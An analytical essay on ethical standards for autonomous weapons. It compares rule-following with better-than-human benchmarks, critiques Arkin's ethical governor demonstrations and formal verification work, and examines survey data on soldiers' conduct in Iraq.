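# Ethical Standards for Military Robots: Following the Rules or Behaving Better Than Humans

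## The two standards and where they came from

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the late 2000s, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have argued about how well such a machine must behave before an army may use it, and much of the argument has been about two standards. Under the rule-following standard, a robot is acceptable if it reliably follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement. Under the comparative standard, it is acceptable if someone has shown that it behaves at least as well as humans doing the same task in similar circumstances. A machine can meet one standard and fail the other, although the two sound similar and some early writers moved from one to the other within a paragraph.

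### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure such things as heat, shape or speed, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of, say, one type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The user therefore does not choose the particular object the weapon hits, and probably does not know in advance which one it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

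Much old equipment fits this description, including landmines, the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target to strike. None of these needs artificial intelligence. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to choose its target does not fit, and neither does software that only helps staff officers decide. According to the ICRC, armies today mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a person supervising. The comparison with soldiers hardly comes up in these cases, since nobody proposes replacing a missile-defence gun with a rifleman, but it matters once a weapon has to operate among people.

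The definition of "autonomous weapons" has long been disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Noah Tan wrote that no one could agree on what the term meant. The main definitions are nevertheless similar. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari cites the ICRC's phrase about weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, along with a similar one from the chair of a United Nations expert group. That group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), refers to weapons and components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target". Sari calls selection the core of the definition in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

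The chair of the expert group told the committee preparing the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that states had adopted the group's final report, which includes a definition of autonomous weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before that, in a recorded United Nations session, the chair explained two points of interpretation. The chair said that a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it only a class of targets and the system itself determines which objects in that class to strike. The case is different when the people planning the attack have picked out one particular enemy formation.

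### The rules a robot would have to keep

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the body of treaties and customs that limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Most of the debate about robots concerns three of its rules.

*Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objects. It also protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. An example in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows why distinction is hard for a machine with a fixed target profile. An army uses a civilian bus to carry troops, then returns it to ordinary service. The bus is a lawful target while the army uses it and a civilian object afterwards, but it looks the same throughout.

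*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. For example, a sniper on the roof of an inhabited block of flats is a lawful target. A single rifle shot at the sniper would be proportionate, but a bomb that brings down the building with forty families inside almost certainly would not be.

*Precautions* are the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. If a drone crew sees a truck pull up at a depot and has enough fuel to watch for ten more minutes, it should keep watching to see whether soldiers or farm workers climb out.

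*Rules of engagement* are orders that set when and how a force may fight, within the limits of IHL. They are often stricter than the law. A commander might forbid all fire into a market square during trading hours, even at an armed enemy the troops could lawfully shoot. A robot that fired there would break its orders without necessarily breaking the law.

Engineers can write some of these rules into software, such as a no-fire zone, but others are harder to encode. The ICRC argues that deciding who is a combatant or what is a military objective takes judgement about context and values that no formula fully captures. It also holds that the legal duties bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, not the machine, so "the robot complied with the law" is shorthand for saying that the people using it did. Before activating the weapon, commanders must judge whether every strike it could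 make would be lawful. The two standards are rival ways of deciding when they know enough about the machine to use it.

### Arkin's prediction

The comparative standard owes most to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2010 Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that robots could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do. He did not expect perfection from them. His case rested on six expected advantages:

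1. A robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a figure is holding a rifle may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, and a commander can sacrifice it.
2. Robots will carry better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls and instruments that pick up vibrations in the ground.
3. Engineers can build them without the anger, fear and frustration that cloud a soldier's judgement.
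4. They can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of people under stress to bend new facts until they fit what they already expect. Arkin regards this as a partial cause of the disaster in 1988 in which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.
5. They can combine information from many sources faster than a person can before firing.
6. In a mixed team they could watch everyone's conduct impartially and report violations, and their presence alone might make soldiers behave better.

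Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than human soldiers is a prediction. He had survey data on how soldiers in Iraq thought and acted, but for robots he could only describe what engineers might build. He said it was "too early to tell" whether the venture would succeed. The open problems he listed included turning treaties into a form that a machine can reason with and telling combatants from non-combatants.

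The six reasons also differ in how strongly they support letting a machine decide when to fire. Better sensors and faster fusion of information would help a human shooter too, if the army gave soldiers the same feed. An unarmed robot could do the reporting. Even the first reason, which is probably the most intuitive, applies to any weapon whose operator sits somewhere safe. Arkin's own article mentions crews in Nevada who drop bombs in Afghanistan, and cites press reports that blamed drone operators for Afghan civilian deaths. He concludes that distance numbs people to killing, but those cases also suggest that taking the shooter out of danger does not by itself produce careful shooting. Only two of the reasons, the absence of emotion and the absence of scenario fulfilment, require a machine to make the choice. The second is weaker than it looks, because a weapon that matches the world against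 a profile written before the attack can also miss new facts, as the case of the bus shows.

Arkin narrowed the claim in his 2013 paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He still thought the goal attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states. He explicitly excluded the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. His laboratory had by then tested a prototype in simulation, including an "ethical governor" that could block an attack that broke coded rules, and he called this work baby steps. He added that if robots ever did outperform soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them, but he supported a moratorium until then.

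Arkin's standard also changed. In the 2013 essay, a robot had to comply with IHL better than humans do. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) required robots to outperform soldiers "with respect to noncombatant casualties", opposed releasing them into war before they had demonstrated a humanitarian benefit, and said that states should ban the technology if it could not reduce collateral damage. In 2013 he had treated the two measures as one, reasoning that better compliance means fewer dead civilians. Often it does, but a lawful strike can kill civilians within the limits of proportionality, and total deaths also depend on how much fighting there is. The 2020 article promotes robots that let one soldier do the work of many, over larger areas and around the clock. If a robot halves the rate of civilian deaths per engagement (one decision to attack or hold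 fire) but takes part in three times as many engagements, civilian deaths rise by half.

### Better than humans, or merely lawful

Arkin's idea reached military sponsors early. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopted the aim he set out in a 2007 paper. They wanted a machine that performs better than humans on the battlefield, particularly by committing fewer war crimes, rather than one that is ethically infallible. Given the number of unlawful acts by soldiers, they thought this "a low standard to satisfy, though a profoundly important hurdle to clear".

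To reach this goal, they wrote, engineers need not create a truly ethical robot. It seems enough to program one to comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or to act ethically in the specific situations where it will serve, though they conceded that even compliance may be less simple than it sounds. They therefore proposed rule-following as a way to behave better than human soldiers. This argument holds if the program really produces compliance, but fails if the robot applies its rules faithfully to a mistaken picture of the scene. Whether the human standard is low depends on the share of engagements in which soldiers break the law, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. A list of atrocities, however long, does not give that rate.

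George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued for a nearly pure version of the rule-following standard. He thought the word "ethics" had made the debate worse, because some people used it to mean moral intuition, others good outcomes and others legality. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) argued that there is no need for military robots to be ethical, and no reason to want them to be morally better than people. In his view, they need to be safe and reliable, and their programming has to conform to international law and the rules of engagement.

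For legal compliance, he says machines should pass what he named the "Arkin test", which requires them to be "demonstrably capable of meeting or exceeding behavioral benchmarks set by human agents" who perform similar tasks "under similar circumstances". This human benchmark is odd because earlier in the same paragraph he dismissed the wish for robots that are more ethical than humans.

Lucas's test seems less odd given that it measures outward conduct, specifically how often the machine breaks the law, and doesn't require the machine to reason morally. In a footnote, he concedes that calling this a test of robot "morality" is somewhat misleading, and likens it to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's.

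The rest of the explanation is in the eleven precepts he offers as "soft law", meaning good practice that people in a field agree on without a treaty. The fourth requires a force to use whichever available means is expected to comply most closely with the law. Soldiers are usually the other available means, so the robot has to be compared with them. The fifth is the Arkin test itself, and it makes using a robot morally required when the robot is expected both to reduce the risk to one's own people and to comply better with the law. The tenth has testers set quantitative benchmarks of human performance in advance, for the conditions in which they expect the robot to be used.

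The comparison with human performance also meets a practical need. Lucas wants machines that work "without error or accident", yet his eighth precept makes product liability law the remedy for errors that occur despite due care, so he plainly does not expect zero errors. Someone then has to decide how many are tolerable, and the human record supplies a figure. The law still determines what counts as a failure in his scheme.

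The remaining precepts mostly set out what is permitted and who is to blame. A lawful mission stays lawful when reliable software replaces the pilot. An army must reduce the risk to its own troops as much as possible and has no duty to give its opponents technological parity. Developers must test rigorously, and those who falsify test results face prosecution, in the worst case for war crimes. Everyone involved must attend a compliance seminar of at least eight hours. The sixth precept matters most here because it qualifies the Arkin test by forbidding armies to leave the decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight. Even if a robot matched the best soldiers, Lucas would still want a person overseeing it. Whether an autonomous weapon can ever meet that condition depends on what "oversight" means, including whether a supervisor who can only call off a strike is enough.

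### Where the standards come apart

An invented example of two similar checkpoints shows the difference. At the first, careful soldiers wrongfully kill 2 people in every 1,000 engagements, where "wrongfully" means that the law protected the person at that moment. At the second, a badly led unit wrongfully kills 20. An army is considering four robots as replacements, and the table compares each robot's wrongful deaths per 1,000 engagements with those of the soldiers it would replace.

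| | No worse than the soldiers | Worse than the soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps every coded rule** | Robot A, first checkpoint: 1 against 2 | Robot B, first checkpoint: 6 against 2 |
| **Breaks the law in some engagements** | Robot C, second checkpoint: 5 against 20 | Robot D, second checkpoint: 30 against 20 |

Robots A and D are easy to judge. Robot B's software lets it fire only at a person who carries a rifle, has crossed the warning line and is outside every no-fire zone. Six times, its sensors mistake a shovel or a camera tripod for a rifle. Each time, the code's conditions are met, and the robot fires and kills a civilian. A careful soldier would usually have noticed the children walking alongside, or waited a little longer.

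Robot C recognises weapons very well but cannot recognise surrender, which Arkin listed as an unsolved problem in 2013. It kills five fighters who have their hands up. The unit it replaces killed four times as many people, out of fear and anger. Robot C easily meets the comparative standard, but all five killings violate IHL, which prohibits attacks on people who are surrendering and makes no exception for attackers who do this less often than others.

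A defender of rule-following can fairly object that Robot B followed its code but not IHL, because the principle of distinction concerns people, not sensor readings. But to fail Robot B on that ground, the tester has to count its mistakes and decide how many are too many. If no mistakes were allowed, the careful soldiers would fail too, so the defender needs a benchmark, as Lucas did.

Robot C is an awkward case for defenders of comparison. Rejecting it means fifteen more wrongful deaths per 1,000 engagements if the badly led unit stays at its post, which is a strong reason to accept the robot. But the army could also send the careful soldiers there, and if they kept up their record, 2 people would die instead of 5. Robot B's result also depends on which soldiers it is compared with. If it were moved to the second checkpoint and its error rate held, it would pass at 6 against 20 with no change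 to its code. Lucas's tenth precept requires the human figure to be fixed before the trial, which stops a tester from choosing a convenient one afterwards. But it does not settle whether the figure should come from the soldiers the robot would replace or from the best ones the army could send.

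## Laboratory demonstrations of robots that follow coded rules

Between 2006 and 2009, Ronald Arkin's laboratory wrote software meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, far less than any of his earlier defence grants, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. The best-known product is the ethical governor. Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that it is usually credited as the first working program for ethical reasoning in a machine.

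The grant also paid for an online survey. In the project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) wrote that 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figure may not hold for the wider public.

### From sensor readings to a verdict

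The governor sits between the robot's ordinary control software, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe bounds. When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor allows it, replaces it with an acceptable alternative or cancels it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, use set notation to express the aim that the robot's response ρ must never belong to the set of unethical lethal responses. Most of the program's work is deciding what belongs in that set.

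In the design, the robot's sensing software gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. If λ is below a threshold τ set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it may manoeuvre for a better look. Another module combines the sensor data with maps and mission data and writes short statements such as "target is discriminated" (identified with enough certainty), "target within kill zone" or "target near a cultural landmark". It posts them on a shared store, the "evidence blackboard", and recomputes them each time the control software proposes an action.

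The rules are records in a database. Each has a type (prohibition or obligation), a source, a description in plain English, a switch that turns it on or off for the mission, and a logical form. The laws of war stay in long-term memory, while the rules of engagement for one mission go into short-term memory. The rule on cultural property has this logical form:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

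If both statements are on the blackboard, the prohibition applies and the governor suppresses the attack. If no prohibition applies, the program looks for an obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and needs at least one. The whole test fits on a line:

fire only if D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ H

Here D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and H means that the expected civilian harm is acceptable. The governor is stricter than the law because it lets the robot fire only when an obligation applies. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that permission alone is not a good enough reason for a robot to kill. If the robot finds a lawful target that nobody has ordered it to attack, it continues its mission. If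 an identified target surrenders or is wounded, the program reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and calls friendly troops to take them prisoner.

The robot therefore holds its fire if an order is missing, but a missing fact can allow an attack. If a shrine is not on the map and the sensors fail to recognise it, no statement about a landmark reaches the blackboard, so the prohibition does not apply and the attack can go ahead.

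### Weighing civilian harm against the target

An attack that passes the logical rules still has to be proportionate. The prototype searches for a way to carry it out:

1. It takes the weapon that is most effective against the target.
2. It goes through the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, and discards any that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital.
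3. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", meaning casualties and damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the least.
4. If the target is important enough to justify that much harm, it fires from there.
5. If not, it moves to a less effective weapon and repeats the search. When it runs out of weapons, it holds fire.

Importance, or "military necessity", runs from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium, and level 5 allows high. Arkin's team invented these limits for the demonstration, along with the weapon data:

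| Weapon | Effectiveness against a convoy of 2–4 vehicles | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The roboticist Noel Sharkey objects in *Killing Made Easy* that nobody has an objective measure of disproportionate suffering, and that commanders judge it subjectively. The five levels do not resolve his objection, because a person still has to decide that a convoy rates a 2 and how many deaths count as "low". The program then applies that person's judgement the same way each time, which is useful if the judgement was sound.

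### The convoy and the cemetery

Arkin's team described two scenarios in detail. In both, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route over the same simulated map. Its orders allow it to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two areas called kill zones. No important targets are known to be in the area, so necessity is at level 2.

In the second zone, the drone identifies an enemy convoy. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack. The governor finds no applicable prohibition because the convoy is inside the zone and is not itself protected. The obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the search for a proportionate attack begins with the GBU-12.

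One release position is prohibited because it would put the hospital inside the circle of structural damage. Others would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a level 2 target. Eventually the program finds a position that spares both buildings. The strike would still hit the taxi, and its occupants may die, but level 2 allows low collateral damage, so the governor permits the strike.

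The search stops at the first acceptable weapon, so the drone never considers its Hellfires. In the invented figures, a missile harms civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000, so a missile might have spared the people in the taxi. It would also have been much less likely to destroy the convoy. Even all four missiles would have had only about a 59% chance, assuming an independent 20% chance for each. A commander could reasonably choose either weapon. Arkin's team says that the program follows the "principle of double intention", which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths. But the program does this only by choosing among release positions for one weapon. If someone had entered level 1 instead of level 2, the program would have had to reject the bomb and try the missiles. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which Arkin later wrote with Wagner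 and colleagues, reuses the convoy in a method for scoring how ready a weapon is.

In the first zone, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software again proposes an attack, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the strike. It also reports the reason to a human commander.

The governor allowed the attack on the convoy near a hospital but not the one on the fighters near a landmark. The plain-English rules do not explain this difference, because both protect the place itself from attack. The results differ because the coded cultural rule covers any target near a landmark, while the coded hospital rule applied only when the blast reached the building. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) writes that computer commands are completely specific, moral principles can be very abstract, and laws usually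 lie somewhere between. A programmer who turns a law into a command must therefore settle questions that the law leaves open, as happened here.

### What people can override

A person can override the governor. One operator can stop an attack with a control that works like an emergency stop. Arkin and colleagues would require two people to force an attack that the governor has blocked, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The screen lists each rule that the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator has to tick them off. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the soldiers controlling it, and they bear the responsibility.

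The override reverses whatever verdict the governor has reached. Without further safeguards, this would be dangerous. If an operator pressed stop and the governor then changed its own verdict to "do not fire", the override would turn that verdict into permission to fire. The two-person rule guards against this. The designers doubted that operators should be able to force an attack at all, and thought that without this power "the system can only err on the side of not firing". That is true of operator errors, but a governor working from false information can still permit an attack it should have blocked.

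The laboratory did build a component that reacts to such mistakes. After a strike, the "ethical adaptor" compares the observed damage with the estimate made beforehand. If the damage is worse than expected, it adds to a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, by the formula

guilt = a(β − θ)

where β rises with casualties and with damage beyond what the target's importance allowed, θ is a threshold for the robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. As the total grows, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first, and at the maximum it disables all of them until people have reviewed the mission. In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian casualties, but troops on the ground then find two dead noncombatants. The designers picked the weights arbitrarily. The idea is sensible, but it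 acts only after civilians have died, and only if somebody counts them correctly.

### What the scenarios tested

Arkin's team wrote the scenarios and ran them in MissionLab, its own simulator. Two are described in detail above, and Arkin's 2009 book contains others. The scenarios tested feasibility, and the governor did what its designers intended. It blocked the attack on the funeral and steered the bomb away from the buildings. The program applies a rule once someone has coded it and supplied the facts. The team ran only a few hand-written scenarios, so there is no error rate to report.

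The scenarios also provided the necessary information up front, as Dennis and Fisher point out, so the robot did not have to recognize objects itself. Arkin's team acknowledged this, calling it a major assumption that a robot could tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues still described that ability as "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Robot B in the checkpoint example, which mistook shovels for rifles, would have passed these scenarios easily, because the simulator would have identified the rifles for it.

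The control software also made the governor look good. For the demonstration, the team set the software to attack every enemy it identified, and noted that a robot in real service would probably have ethical limits built into that layer too. The demonstration showed that the governor could restrain this program, but it is much easier to behave better than such a program than to behave better than a trained soldier.

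Arkin and colleagues tested a related tool, the "responsibility advisor", which tells operators about their duties before a mission. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two missions, and the team checked that the right warnings appeared. They planned further experiments to find out whether people who received the advice followed the law more closely than people who did not. Those experiments would at least have measured human conduct, though they would have tested the advice rather than the robot.

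### Proofs about a robot's choices

Testing a program on a handful of scenarios can easily miss the one combination of facts that makes it go wrong. For small programs, computer scientists have a stronger method called model checking, in which software checks every state the program can reach against a stated requirement.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied formal verification to a "consequence engine", a relative of the governor that simulates each available action and picks the one with the least harmful predicted outcome. The setting was civilian. In earlier trials by Winfield's group, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal while similar robots, standing in for people, headed towards a hole. It could save one by blocking its path. The robot always succeeded when one "person" was in danger, but with two it rescued at least one in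 about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

For the proof, the researchers rewrote the engine and placed it in a simulated grid of five squares by five, since the method they used needs a finite number of states. They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They proved something narrower:

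□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

The box means "always", and B(r, x) means that robot r believes x, where a belief is a statement stored in its memory. Roughly, the formula means that if the robot has recorded that person 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never record that person 1 has fallen in. The formula covers only the robot's records, so if its sensors never register the person, the condition is never met and the formula stays true even if the person falls in.

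The researchers proved the same thing for person 2, and then calculated that person 2 fell into the hole about 72% of the time. Both results are right. The robot made no forbidden choice, but its first move took it to the far corner of the grid, and whenever person 2 was in danger after that, the hole was in the way.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine by itself. They gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that it predicted would leave a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for all the other actions. No practical number of trials with real robots could establish this so firmly. The result depends on the engine's predictions, however, and the researchers acknowledge that the quality of its simulator limits the engine.

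Work on unmanned aircraft has the same limit. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program that chooses between flight plans in emergencies. Each plan comes labelled with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people", and a policy ranks the violations. Model checking showed that ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle only when the alternatives are worse, but not that the labels were correct.

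*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) extends the earlier methods by using Petri nets, which are mathematical models of processes that move from one state to another. It also discusses how to test whether a machine's ethics are good, as distinct from whether the machine follows them. One proposal, an "ethical Turing test", compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's, but both are given the facts of the dilemma.

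A similar proof for the governor would be useful because it could guarantee that no attack goes ahead while the blackboard holds a statement that triggers a prohibition, whatever else is on it. But an army would not learn from the proof how often that statement would be missing when it should be there.

### Sharkey's objections and current AI

In about 2010, Sharkey doubted that robots could get the facts they need. He thought cameras, lasers and heat sensors might show "whether something is a human or at least an animal, but not much else". He asked how a robot would tell a bus full of schoolchildren from a bus full of guards, but accepted that the problem would be smaller if the enemy wore clearly marked uniforms.

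This is out of date as a general claim about machine vision. In 2024 Schieman listed image recognition among the hard problems on which AI had made breakthroughs. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 can describe people's clothing, apparent age and activity in a clear photograph. If the camera could see through the bus windows, such a model would probably recognise the children. Cases are harder when the relevant fact is not in the picture. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and better image recognition helps only if the robot has also seen what he did earlier or has reliable information from elsewhere. Arkin expected networks of sensors to provide such information. Perhaps they will, but that needs testing in places where people are trying to hide.

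Sharkey also objects that the law does not define "civilian" precisely enough for a computer to apply a rule such as "if civilian, do not shoot". The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants, and adds that anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A programmer can code the rule about doubt, at least roughly, by making "do not fire" the default, but it is harder to make a robot recognise when someone's status is in doubt.

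I think this objection has lost most of its original force.

Image classifiers and language models learn categories from examples, so nobody has to write the definitions down. In 2009 Arkin and colleagues kept this kind of machine learning out of the ethical components because people can inspect and correct explicit rules. If a neural network decides who is a civilian, people can still inspect the rule "do not attack civilians", but not how the network makes that decision, which matters most. Model checking would also cover only the rule and not the network's judgement. The threshold τ helps only if the certainty scores are accurate. If one in five targets with a score of 95% is actually a civilian, the governor will allow those attacks even though every rule is still in place.

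Sharkey's remaining objection is that choosing whom to kill takes common sense, meaning awareness of the situation and understanding of other people's intentions. His examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Arkin's governor handles the burial, but only because someone wrote a rule about cultural landmarks and the funeral was in a cemetery. If the insurgents had buried their dead in an open field, that rule would not have applied.

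Language models do better here than Sharkey expected of any machine. A current model can read a written account of armed men lowering a body into a grave, recognize a burial without a rule about cemeteries, and explain why it matters. So it is no longer plausible that machines cannot do this sort of reasoning. But in a written account, as in Arkin's scenarios, someone has already picked out the facts that matter. A weapon would have to find them quickly in its own sensor data, while opponents might try to trick it by putting weapons on a school roof, as Sharkey suggests.

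People also misidentify targets. Sharkey recounts a case in which CIA drone operators in Afghanistan mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile, killing three people who, according to later reports, were locals collecting scrap metal. To test whether a robot with a governor would make fewer such mistakes, researchers would have to give soldiers and the robot the same scenes and count the errors of each. Arkin's final report describes no such trial. The project's closest comparison with people is the cemetery scenario, which his team based loosely on a real event. In 2006 the US military had a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in its sights and chose not to bomb them, and the governor made the same choice in the scenario.

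## What is known about how human soldiers behave

Part of Arkin's case for military robots is that people behave badly in war. In 2013 he wrote that humanity has a "rather dismal record" on the battlefield, and that it is unreasonable to expect a significant number of soldiers to strictly follow the laws of war. The only source he cited for the claim about soldiers was a survey of American troops in Iraq. The comparative standard requires a human baseline, the measured conduct of the people a robot would replace, and the survey provides much less of one than its fame suggests.

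### The survey of troops in Iraq

Between August and October 2006, a three-person army team led by Colonel Carl Castro surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. People usually call the survey MHAT-IV because this was the army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team there. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General reported the results in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team mostly studied stress, suicide and morale, but it also asked about ethics, which earlier teams had not done, because commanders in Iraq had requested it.

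*Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the army's own summary, reports that about 10% of the troops admitted mistreating civilians, which meant damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, "when not necessary". According to the advocacy group Human Rights First, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines in the survey agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

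These results are poor, but the survey's design limits what they show. Soldiers answered on a five-point scale, so the 45% who did not agree that they would report a killing include those who chose the middle option. Breton (2013) points out in *International Military Practice Amidst Ethical Heterogeneity* that the questionnaire also did not define "torture". The Los Angeles Times, in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, noted that army rules banned any physical contact during questioning, so some respondents may have been thinking of a shove and others of something far worse.

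The published figures also conflict. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), a study by army doctors, found that 44% of soldiers (581 of 1,320) would report a killing. It also found that 13% had damaged property unnecessarily, but the table that Breton reprints from the original gives 9%. If 13% damaged property, the total for all mistreatment cannot be 10%. Perhaps the lower figures come from a subgroup, or include an adjustment for rank or time in Iraq. Anyone who used this survey as a benchmark would first have to choose between the two sets of figures.

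The respondents were also serving in a particularly violent place. The Sun Journal reported that 62% of the soldiers and 66% of the Marines knew someone who had been seriously injured or killed, or had seen a member of their own team become a casualty. Their answers may not describe troops in a quieter war. The answers are also uncertain because people tend to under-report their own misconduct, even on anonymous forms. The respondents decided for themselves what was "necessary", so a soldier who kicked in the wrong door may have considered that necessary.

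The most serious problem for Arkin's purpose is that the team asked only whether a soldier had done something at least once, and none of the published behaviour questions covered unlawful shootings by the respondent. A soldier who hit one civilian in nine months of daily patrols counts the same as one who did it every week, so the answers give no rate per engagement. An armed drone would score zero on the questions about hitting and kicking only because it is physically unable to do either.

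### How far an hour of training moved the figures

The army repeated the survey in 2007 and got almost the same answers. The general commanding in central Iraq then ordered ethics training for everyone under him. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, leaders showed their own subordinates short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed with them what the soldiers on screen should have done. Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, one surveyed before the training and the other about three months after it.

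| Share of soldiers | All units, 2006 | All units, 2007 | One brigade, before training | Same brigade, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 37% | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Said unit members ignored the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
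| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent | 44% | 41% | 42% | 64% |

The fall in property damage is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in hitting and kicking could be. Because the army trained the whole division, the researchers had no untrained group for comparison, and the brigade may have improved for other reasons. However, it had seen more fighting by the second survey, and soldiers across Iraq who had served longer tended to report more misconduct, so a rise would have been less surprising than a fall. I have less trust in the jump in willingness to report, because the soldiers' leaders had recently told them what the right answer was. Warner and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the jump, since the forms were anonymous.

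The amount of combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. Harben's summary had linked misconduct to mental-health problems, but post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted mistreatment once the researchers controlled for combat. Lucas's test compares robots with people "under similar circumstances", so the fighting they face needs to be equally intense. Comparing a robot on a quiet road with soldiers who are under attack every day would be worthless, because the robot's easier conditions would make it look good.

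### Mistakes about who is the enemy

Many of the civilians whom armies kill die because someone mistook them for the enemy. A survey about misconduct will miss these deaths because they are mistakes rather than knowing abuse, such as kicking a prisoner.

*Beyond the Ban*, by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, attributes nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war to human misidentification. The figure comes from *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report by Larry Lewis for the research organisation CNA. It can hardly include all the war's civilian casualties, because insurgents' bombs killed and injured a great many civilians. It presumably refers to harm done by American and allied forces, which was the subject of Lewis's work.

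Even so, the figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate. It would be half whether troops killed 4 civilians in 1,000 engagements, 2 of them through misidentification, or killed 40, 20 of them through misidentification. Engineers can still use it to decide what to work on, since a weapon that recognised targets perfectly could have prevented at most about half of that harm.

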